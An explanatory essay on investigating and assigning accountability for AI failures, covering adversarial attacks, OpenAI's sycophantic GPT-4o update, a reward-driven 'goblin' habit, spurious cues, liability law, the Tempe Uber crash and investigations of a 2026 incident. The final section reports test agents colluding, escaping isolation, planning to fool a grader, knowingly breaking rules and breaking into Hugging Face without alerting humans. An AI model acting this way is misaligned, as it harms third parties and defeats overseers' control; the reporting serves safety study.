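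The explanation has not led to a fix either. Freiesleben and Grote say that it turns the problem into separating legitimate patterns from illegitimate ones, or causes from mere associations, and they consider both tasks extremely hard. Making a network ignore the fragile patterns may also make it less accurate on ordinary pictures, because those patterns carry information.

The best-known defense is adversarial training, in which engineers attack a network during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered pictures. It helps, but researchers have often overestimated how well such defenses work. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with a standard set of attacks. In most cases, the models' accuracy under attack was more than 10 percentage points lower than earlier tests had indicated.

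Progress since then has been slow on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 defended models on the main leaderboard for attacks that change each color value by at most 8 on a scale of 255. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a model from 2024 was still in first place. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes research in which larger models trained on more data resisted attacks better, but the improvement leveled off near 90% accuracy, partly because some altered pictures fooled people too. Perfect accuracy may therefore be the wrong goal.

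Even 90% would be a success against only that one kind of attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* also mentions that leading models can be vulnerable to simple shifts and rotations, and that changing a picture's hue and saturation can reduce some networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%. Making language models larger does not consistently make them more robust. Researchers have had a good explanation of these failures since 2019, but anyone who relies on a model that people might attack still needs other protection.

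### A withdrawal before the explanation was complete

The reverse also happens. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also encouraged people's anger, negative emotions and impulsive plans. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

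OpenAI said it was still working to understand fully what had gone wrong. On May 2 it offered an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check. When OpenAI published its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had already withdrawn the update but was still testing new fixes.

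OpenAI's return to the old version shows that a company can deal with an unexpected failure before explaining it. OpenAI needed to know only that the new version was worse and that it still had the old one. The old version had been in use for some time, so people had much better evidence about it than about any repair. A company can't go back if it has deleted the old version, and going back doesn't help if the fault has been there from the beginning.

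Withdrawing the update protected users but didn't show OpenAI how to make the next one safe. For that, OpenAI needed some explanation of the failure, much of it about the company rather than the model. The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. Its release process had no test for flattery, and it promised to add one. Such a test can catch the same failure again even if nobody works out how much each training change contributed to it.

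### An explanation that led to a repair

A year later, OpenAI published a more complete explanation of a less serious problem. Its models had started mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%.

The habit became worse with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at which users were seeing the creatures. ChatGPT then had an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared outputs from training and found that, in 76.2% of the data sets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers with creatures in them.

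This did not explain why goblins also appeared for people who had never chosen the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked the habit during training and found that it grew at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy instructions. It concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy personality to other settings, probably helped by training models on earlier models' outputs.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. If that setting produced two-thirds of the creature mentions and nothing else changed, mentions should have fallen by about two-thirds. OpenAI's records do show a drop for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy setting. OpenAI had to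 add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, telling the model to avoid mentioning them.

The first drop required very little explanation, since anyone who knew the 66.7% figure could have decided to retire the setting without knowing anything about rewards. The deeper explanation matters for later models because OpenAI learned from it what to remove from training. The rise in GPT-5.5 is consistent with that explanation, since a habit that had spread beyond the Nerdy setting would persist after that setting was retired. The decisive test would be a model trained from the start without the reward, but OpenAI's account gives no figures for one.

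The failure was also unusually easy to investigate, because a computer can count the word "goblin" in millions of responses and almost every use of it was a symptom. No single word identifies flattery that reliably, and a car that brakes for a shadow once in 10,000 trips leaves very few cases to compare.

### Finding a fault nobody has suspected

Engineers would rather find such faults before anyone gets hurt. Many faults in image classifiers come from spurious cues, which appear alongside the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with it. One network recognized horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended signals. Ordinary tests often miss the problem because the test pictures contain the same cues, so a model can look very reliable until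 someone uses it on pictures without them.

Explanation tools can help with this problem, as when a map highlights the copyright tag, but most of their well-known successes involve cues that are obvious once someone points them out. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether the tools also work when people don't know what to look for. They built faulty models on purpose, for example by adding a hospital's tag to all the hand X-rays of children before puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images made the model switch to the associated answer more than 85% of the time.

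When the researchers knew about the cue and it was visible, maps of important features usually highlighted it. The maps were much less useful when the cue was a blurred background. They also tended to highlight the tag even for models that ignored it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some of them about possible spurious cues. These were the median ratings:

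| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and saw the importance of named concepts, such as stripes, rated the faulty model below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the tools was effective without a warning. That seems slightly harsh, because each of the three tools lowered the faulty model's median rating by a point even without a warning. But the training pictures lowered the sound model's rating just as much, and few hospitals would reject a model because of a rating of 3.

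Later work has weakened this result but not overturned it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) used a different measure and found that some tools may detect unknown cues. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, still describes such cues, especially complex ones, as difficult to find with standard tools without help from someone who knows the subject. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that explanations depend more on what stands out in a picture than on what is informative for the task, which may explain the false alarms.

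The tools should be more useful after a failure than before one, because the failure is a warning. An engineer who knows that a model misread a particular X-ray can compare it with others and guess which cue misled the model. Adebayo and colleagues got better results from the tools when the cue was known. But the engineer still has to add and remove the cue to see whether the model's answer changes. Otherwise, she may blame a tag that the model ignored.

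Once engineers know the cue, explanations can help them correct the model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared several ways of doing this when data are scarce and the cue is almost always present. Methods that used explanations generally did better than those that did not. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which makes small changes to pictures that alter the model's answer. It then adds the changed pictures to the training data so that the cue no longer goes with one answer.

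Most of the other methods need someone to label which training pictures contain the cue. Labeling by hand is often impractical, and an automatic tool struggled when the cue was complex or when very few pictures broke the pattern. Only pictures that break the pattern show whether a model has stopped relying on the cue. Delzer and Bender found that with so few of them, engineers can't reliably tell which corrected model is best. The robotaxi company has the same problem with only 11 low-sun trips. No explanation tool can make up for the missing trips, so the company will have to do more driving when the sun is low.

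## Accountability: who must answer for a failure

Finding the cause of a rare failure can take months, and engineers may never find it. Meanwhile, the driver who ran into the braking robotaxi has a damaged van and wants to know who will answer for it.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an "actor" and a "forum". The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about EU officials, but the definition suits companies too. If the robotaxi company is the actor, the forum could be a court, a road-safety regulator or a journalist, and the consequence could be a fine or bad publicity. The consequences need only be possible, but Bovens thinks that without that possibility the actor is just providing information.

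On this definition, the actor has to explain its conduct, which may or may not include how its software works. For example, NHTSA investigated phantom braking in Teslas. The agency can demand information from a carmaker and order a recall, so Tesla was accountable to it for the braking, even though the public never learned the cause.

A company can also explain a failure fully without being accountable for it. OpenAI published a detailed account of why its models kept mentioning goblins, but it did so voluntarily and chose what to include. Bovens says that this kind of transparency falls short of accountability because no particular forum has to examine the information. Customers can leave, which is a kind of consequence, but Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, describe a king whose fear of rebellion may make him rule more carefully. He still isn't accountable, because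 he doesn't owe his subjects an account of what he does. A company that worries only about losing customers is in a similar position.

### Paying without knowing why

Gladys Escola, a waitress, suffered a deep cut when a bottle of Coca-Cola broke in her hand. She couldn't show exactly what the bottling company had done wrong, but in 1944 the California Supreme Court upheld her award because bottles don't usually explode unless somebody has been careless. Justice Roger Traynor wanted to go further and make manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they hadn't been careless, since they could best prevent such accidents and insure against them. California adopted his view in 1963.

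Traynor's rule is a form of strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm without proof of fault. Under such a rule, a court could award the van driver damages even though nobody understood the neural network that triggered the braking.

But strict liability for products doesn't entirely remove the need for explanation, because the injured person must normally prove that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the harm. This is difficult if the product is opaque. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, tries to address this problem. Courts must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person can show that a defect is likely. Hard braking on a clear road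 looks like an obvious malfunction, but a credit limit that is too low doesn't, and the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses anyway.

An insurer could pay the van driver the next morning without anyone questioning the robotaxi company. In Bovens's terms, that would be a consequence without an account. Having to pay gives the company a reason to look for the cause, but the reason is weaker for a smaller company. Suppose the fault causes one crash in every million trips, each crash costs the company $50,000, and finding and fixing the fault would cost $2 million. A company that makes 100 million trips a year pays $5 million a year for crashes, so it will want to fix the fault at once. A company that makes 5 million trips a year pays $250,000 and would need eight years to recover the cost of the repair, even though its passengers face the same risk on each trip.

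### Who can demand an explanation

Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022) argue in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* that the requirements in official lists for trustworthy AI achieve little unless someone can hold a company to them. They arrange the requirements in a sequence. Transparency makes information available, interpretability makes it understandable, and explanation selects some of it for a particular audience. In these three steps, the company largely decides what to offer. The next step, "reviewability", lets other people get the information they need to check the system themselves. The last step is accountability, which gives the earlier ones much of their purpose.

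An explanation of a robotaxi's failure can be true and still leave out the worst part, such as how many other cars have the same fault. The passenger may never learn that number, but a regulator who can demand it will.

Williams and colleagues go a little too far in doubting that the other requirements could have any practical impact without accountability. OpenAI traced the goblins to a training reward and removed that reward, apparently because it wanted better models. Their argument is more convincing when an explanation would embarrass the company or cost it money.

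How much explanation a forum needs also depends on its purpose. Williams and colleagues mention compensation, punishment, public reassurance and better incentives. A court that only wants to compensate the van driver needs to know that the car braked for no good reason and what the repairs cost. A regulator deciding whether the cars can go back on the road needs to know much more.

Gillis and Simons would first decide who must justify what to whom, and then what anyone should explain. They think the debate about a right to explanation has focused too much on describing models to individuals, who have little information or expertise. They would rather make companies justify their choices, including what they wanted the system to achieve and how they built it, to well-equipped regulators.

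Individuals still need to be able to challenge decisions about themselves, an ability researchers call contestability. For *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 14 experts on the design and regulation of AI. The experts sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest decisions, then considered an algorithm that a French welfare agency uses to flag possible fraud. They distinguished challenges in court from challenges through other channels, and individual challenges from collective ones. They also thought that explanation and contestability depend on each other. For example, a woman flagged for fraud can challenge the decision effectively only if she knows the reason for it and someone at the agency can change it. The study covers specialists' views, though people on welfare might have different priorities.

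### Explaining a decision and justifying it

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) think people affected by automated decisions need a justification more than an explanation. They distinguish "motivating" reasons, which move someone to act, from "normative" reasons, which count in favor of the action. In one of their examples, John suspects he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because he knows the donation service will test it. His reason explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk.

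In another example, an algorithm gives a patient called Tom a low place in the queue for a kidney. Babic and colleagues argue that tools like LIME and SHAP are supposed to give him a motivating reason but fail to do even that. He needs to know whether his place is fair. The people who run the queue would have to defend it by citing factors such as medical need and the chance of success, and perhaps a rule that race must never count. If the algorithm had put 50 white patients in their fifties and in poor health ahead of 50 healthy Black patients in their twenties, the ranking would be very hard to defend, however well someone explained it.

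Babic and colleagues conclude that a reliable model can deserve trust without an explanation if people can justify its use. They also argue that understanding a system is not enough for trust. They imagine a simple, transparent algorithm that allocates kidneys fairly, except that it lowers a patient's chances if he drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood the algorithm would trust it less.

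Their distinction is less helpful when a system simply malfunctions. Nobody can justify braking for a shadow, because there was no good reason to brake. But the company can try to justify releasing the software, which is the kind of conduct Bovens expects a forum to judge.

Another of their examples shows that justification can also depend on explanation. During a flu outbreak, a hospital treats the sickest patients first and discovers that it is four times as likely to refuse treatment to Black patients as to white ones. The policy may be justified if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. The hospital has to find out why the difference arose before it can defend the policy. It might find the cause by checking the measure against other medical tests, without looking inside a model.

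### Accountability in a breast-screening clinic

*Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (von Eschenbach, 2021) suggests that people should try to make the whole social and technical setting of an AI system trustworthy, not just the system. Breast screening is one such setting. *Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) draws on earlier studies in which researchers watched British medical staff at work.

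Two radiologists read each mammogram, a breast X-ray. The first recorded on a form whether to call the woman back and added a short comment that the second could read. At meetings about treatment, the radiologist, the pathologist and the doctor responsible for the patient presented what they knew. Colleagues questioned surprising results, and the doctor wrote down the decision. The findings behind it were also on record in case anyone doubted it later.

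The researchers also watched radiologists use a prototype program designed to replace the first reader. It marked suspicious areas on the mammogram but gave no reasons, so the radiologists had to supply them, especially when they disagreed with its marks. One dismissed a row of marks because they were "all on innocent things". Another recognized a mark near the edge of the film as a likely flaw in the image because they had seen the program make that mistake before. The radiologists were learning from experience what the program tended to mark, without knowing how it worked.

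The program never went into regular use. Procter and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that it could not explain its output, but it also gave many false alarms, so it is hard to say how much explanations would have helped. They argue that even a more accurate program would need to give reasons, because its accuracy could vary between types of lesion or change over time without anyone noticing. Regular testing might also reveal such variation.

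The Swedish study described earlier, in which an AI system replaced one of the two radiologists, suggests that an opaque program can be useful in screening if it is accurate enough. But if the system and the remaining radiologist both miss a cancer, the patient can ask only the radiologist what they saw.

### When blame falls on the nearest person

If a forum doesn't know why a system failed, it is harder to assign responsibility fairly, and the forum may blame the wrong person. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who wrote that accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility".

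The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls one result a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology and its makers, even if she had little control over what happened. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An indicator light led the operators to think that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, but they still received much of the blame. Another common example is the safety driver in the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona.

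In the Tesla crashes into parked emergency vehicles, Autopilot tended to give up control just before impact, so the driver was usually in control when the car hit something. Someone who knew only that the driver was in control would probably blame the driver. A log of when Autopilot disengaged gives a fairer picture because it shows how little time the driver had to react after that, though the driver was supposed to be watching the road all along. The log doesn't explain why the software missed the vehicle ahead.

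It is also possible for nobody to take the blame. When the Hanssons complained about their Apple Card limits, a customer service representative blamed the algorithm. If several companies are involved, each can blame another. Strict liability can prevent this by deciding in advance who must pay, but it may not divide the cost fairly. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner that produces darker images, and a diagnostic program starts missing tumors. Whether the hospital or the software company should pay depends partly on why the program failed.

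Opacity is therefore an obstacle to accountability when the forum has to decide who was at fault. Good records of who did what and when can often remove part of that obstacle, even if the network remains unexplained.

### What the law requires

European and Californian laws divide the duties to explain, perform well and report failures. The GDPR is the EU's data protection law. In the AI Act, a "provider" is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and "high-risk" systems include many used in hiring and credit scoring.

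| Rule | Who owes the duty | What they owe | To whom | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Organizations that use personal data to make automated decisions | Meaningful information about the logic involved | The person the decision is about | Since 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | Instructions, and enough transparency to interpret the outputs | Organizations that use the system | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
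| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | No particular person; regulators enforce it | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Reports and investigations of serious incidents | National regulators | Probably not before December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Organizations that use certain high-risk systems | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected | Probably not before December 2027 |
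| California's SB 53 | Developers of very large AI models | Reports of critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Since January 2026 |

The most detailed ruling on the GDPR's right to explanation is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, whom the court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her little except that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law by not explaining enough. When CK tried to enforce that decision, the city of Vienna ruled that the agency had met its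 duty to explain, although the agency had told her nothing new.

The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so that she could contest the decision. Handing over a formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people couldn't understand either. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. If the agency used a different score from the one it gave CK, it must explain the difference.

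The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, but someone like CK may find it hard to check. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended giving her the formula, the values it assigned to her, and a list of scores covering the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. Such an answer is easy to understand, but a company can choose which of several true answers to give. If the agency claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show it to a regulator or court, which will decide how much CK can see. A country can't exclude all trade secrets from the right.

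The credit agency owed the explanation even though the phone company had refused the contract. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points to an earlier ruling, from 2023, in which the court treated a credit score as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. This makes it harder for the two companies to send a customer back and forth. Enforcement was very slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian decision and the EU ruling, and the Court of Justice's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) notes that the national court still had to settle the dispute.

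The AI Act treats explanation and performance as separate duties, so a provider can't make up for an unreliable system by describing it well. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the requirements will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as toys. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Companies therefore still lack official standards for how accurate or robust their systems should be.

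Articles 73 and 86 are in a different part of the Act from these requirements, but they also concern high-risk systems, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on them yet. Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident if there is a reasonable likelihood that the system caused the harm, even if it can't yet explain how. The report is usually due within 15 days of the provider learning of the incident. The provider must then investigate, and it can't alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause until it has told the authorities. None of these articles would help the robotaxi's passenger much, because the Act leaves cars mainly to the EU's vehicle-safety laws.

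SB 53 requires even less explanation. Its "critical safety incidents" include a developer losing control of a model that then causes death or injury. The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The standard report includes the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model, but it need not include a cause. Large developers that fail to report can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. By comparison, Gillis and Simons note that the most serious GDPR violations can cost a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. SB 53 also exempts the reports from California's public records law, so the people harmed by a failure have to sue for an account of it, even though the state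 may learn of it within days.

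## Two unexpected failures and their investigations

A company can report a failure to the authorities on time without knowing why it happened. To find the cause, an investigator needs records kept before the failure, permission to read them, and hypotheses that the records could disprove.

### What an investigator needs

Which records matter depends on what might have gone wrong. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, try to match the two for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or a bank account. Their scheme borrows from aviation, where investigators look for causes at every level from an airline's management down to a pilot's slip. Roughly, it works like this:

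| Possible cause | Example | Records that would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factors, or how the developer built the agent | Training rewarded a chatbot for pleasing people, so it flatters them | Documentation of the training, the standing instructions and the software around the model, and access to the system |
| Contextual factors, or the task, tools and information the agent was given | A web page contains hidden instructions to send out private data | Logs of what the agent received and did, and details of its tools |
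| Cognitive errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The agent misunderstands what the user asked for | The agent's written reasoning |

A single failure often has causes of every kind. If an agent obeys a web page's hidden instructions, the causes include both the page and the developer's failure to filter out such text. Each cause suggests a different repair, often by a different person. Ezell and colleagues note that today's public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning. They want developers to keep such records and give them to investigators on request. Written reasoning doesn't always accurately describe what a model did, but investigators are still better off having it.

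Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka made a similar proposal for robots in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). Every robot would carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store what its sensors detected and the relevant details of its internal state. The comparison with aviation is good, except that most AI companies can decide who reads their records after a failure, while an airline can't after a crash.

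The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal from the evaluator METR that companies log every case of serious misbehavior by their agents. Independent researchers would ideally investigate the worst cases, or at least review the company's investigation. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, suggest that insurers require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim, which would give companies a financial reason to keep good records.

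Even complete records may conflict, because a complex machine has many parts and each keeps its own record. *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020) proposes a way to reconcile them. In a self-driving car, a "reasonableness monitor" checks the output of each part, such as the cameras or the route planner, and gives reasons for accepting or doubting it. Another program, the synthesizer, compares these reasons and builds a tree of arguments for one conclusion about the whole car. When the parts disagree, priority rules help it choose, with passenger safety among the goals. Someone can then use the tree to see what supports a conclusion, or what would have changed it.

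In a later summary, *Accountability Layers*, Gilpin (2023) says the aim is to anticipate failures rather than justify them afterwards. The method should be good at showing that two parts of a machine disagreed, but it is less clear that it can show why a neural network inside one of them produced its output. Gilpin tried it on a simulation of a real crash in which that distinction mattered.

### The Tempe crash

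At about 10 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, was in the driver's seat. The next day, Tempe's police chief said anyone would have had trouble avoiding the crash, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows.

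#### What the investigators explained

The car's records showed that its sensors had detected Herzberg despite the shadows. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in November 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 360 feet away. The lidar, which measures distance with laser light and works in the dark, detected her less than half a second later. But the software kept changing how it classified her.

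| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately standing still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
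| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Every time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. Without them, it could not work out which way the pedestrian was moving, so it treated her as stationary. When the classification stayed the same long enough for the software to predict a path, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

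Once the software recognized the danger, it waited. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because the software raised many false alarms, and Uber did not want its cars to brake hard for nothing. A rough calculation shows how much this mattered. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car was traveling at about 43 miles per hour, or 19.2 meters per second, and had about 23 meters left. If it had immediately braked hard, at 7 meters per second squared, its speed on reaching her would have been

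$$v = \sqrt{19.2^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 23} \approx 6.8 \text{ m/s}$$

That is about 15 miles per hour. The car actually hit her at 39.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

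Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks and supervising operators badly, and for doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one a few months earlier, and managers rarely checked the video recordings of operators. The NTSB also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

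#### What they left unexplained

The NTSB did not explain why the software alternated between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". One plausible guess is that a person pushing a bicycle, seen from the side, looked a little like each of them.

Gilpin's approach could have raised an alarm without that explanation. Real objects don't turn from vehicles into bicycles and back, so a monitor could have flagged the labels as unreasonable. Meanwhile, the lidar was detecting something solid moving closer to the car's lane, and a synthesizer that put safety first could have acted on that. Gilpin writes that opaque vision systems have led to pedestrian deaths "without an explanation of how and why". That is true of the labels in the Tempe crash, but the crash as a whole does have an explanation.

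#### What changed

Arizona suspended Uber's tests about a week after the crash, long before anyone had a full explanation. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in Pittsburgh that December, it had changed the car and how it supervised operators. The software now kept an object's history when the object's label changed, and it allowed for people crossing anywhere. Uber had removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's emergency braking on. Each car had two operators again, and a system monitored whether they were paying attention.

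Uber then ran the new software on the sensor data from the night of the crash. The software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before it. This is good evidence that the changes fixed the fault, but only in one scene, which the engineers already knew well. They could not have run the test without the recorded data.

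#### Who answered

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable, eight months before the NTSB published its findings about Uber's safety culture.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The NTSB can't punish anyone, so its criticisms of Uber led to recommendations rather than penalties. Only Vasquez, who was sitting closest to the failure, has a criminal conviction, although the official explanation spread the blame much more widely. Someone could defend that result, because she was watching a show when her job was to watch the road. But the decision not to charge Uber was not based on the best available account of what the company had done.

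### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It ran many copies of the models as agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. Instead, about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared internal service, and some reached the internet. About 700 then took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, where they obtained passwords and private data between July 11 and 13.

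KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. On July 17, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found that the intrusion was connected to its own tests.

#### What the investigators explained

OpenAI published a report on August 26, and METR published one jointly with Redwood Research, another research group, the same day. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the joint report was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on the agents' transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other.

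Both reports begin with impossible tasks. In ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program by using a particular weakness, but some of the weaknesses can't be used that way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to join these discussions.

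According to METR, the agents then found a way, within hours, to produce the correct answer to any task without doing it. They could have submitted these answers and received perfect scores. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the grading program would check how they had got each answer. OpenAI was not using such a check. Much of what the agents did over the following days was meant to fool the check they expected, and that effort led to the break-in.

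Ezell and colleagues would class the impossible tasks as a contextual factor and the mistaken belief about grading as a cognitive error. OpenAI's report adds a system factor. OpenAI reviewed old training records and found that training had sometimes rewarded the main model for getting around restrictions. In one case, an agent had to make a post show a particular time but had no proper way to set it, so it took control of the machine, and training rewarded the result. Such behavior became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model.

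OpenAI says the agents wanted to get into Hugging Face to find solutions to their tasks, but METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the grading worked. METR had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. About 60% seemed mainly interested in the grading, and about 30% in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. But 97 of the 100 mentioned the grading and 89 mentioned solutions or such records, so most mentioned both.

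METR says only that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by the grading. This caution is justified because its researchers did not have time to check the classifications in detail and thought the two motives were often hard to distinguish. Many agents had no clear idea how the break-in would help them and just hoped to find something useful.

It is much more certain that the agents often recognized in their reasoning that they were breaking the rules. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In all the transcripts, METR found three to six cases in which an agent considered whether to alert a human, and none in which an agent tried to do so.

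#### What they left unexplained

METR's agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about the agents' behavior. METR could not investigate how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The explanation based on training rewards therefore comes from OpenAI alone. METR also couldn't test any explanation on the main model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible.

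The records were incomplete. The transcripts did not show when each action took place, so METR's researchers had to reconstruct the times, whereas Uber's car had recorded events to within a fraction of a second. On their early visits, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in the agents' plans until they received a fuller set and learned that it was an agent's name. Even then, they never found out why many of the agents stopped running at the same moment on July 12.

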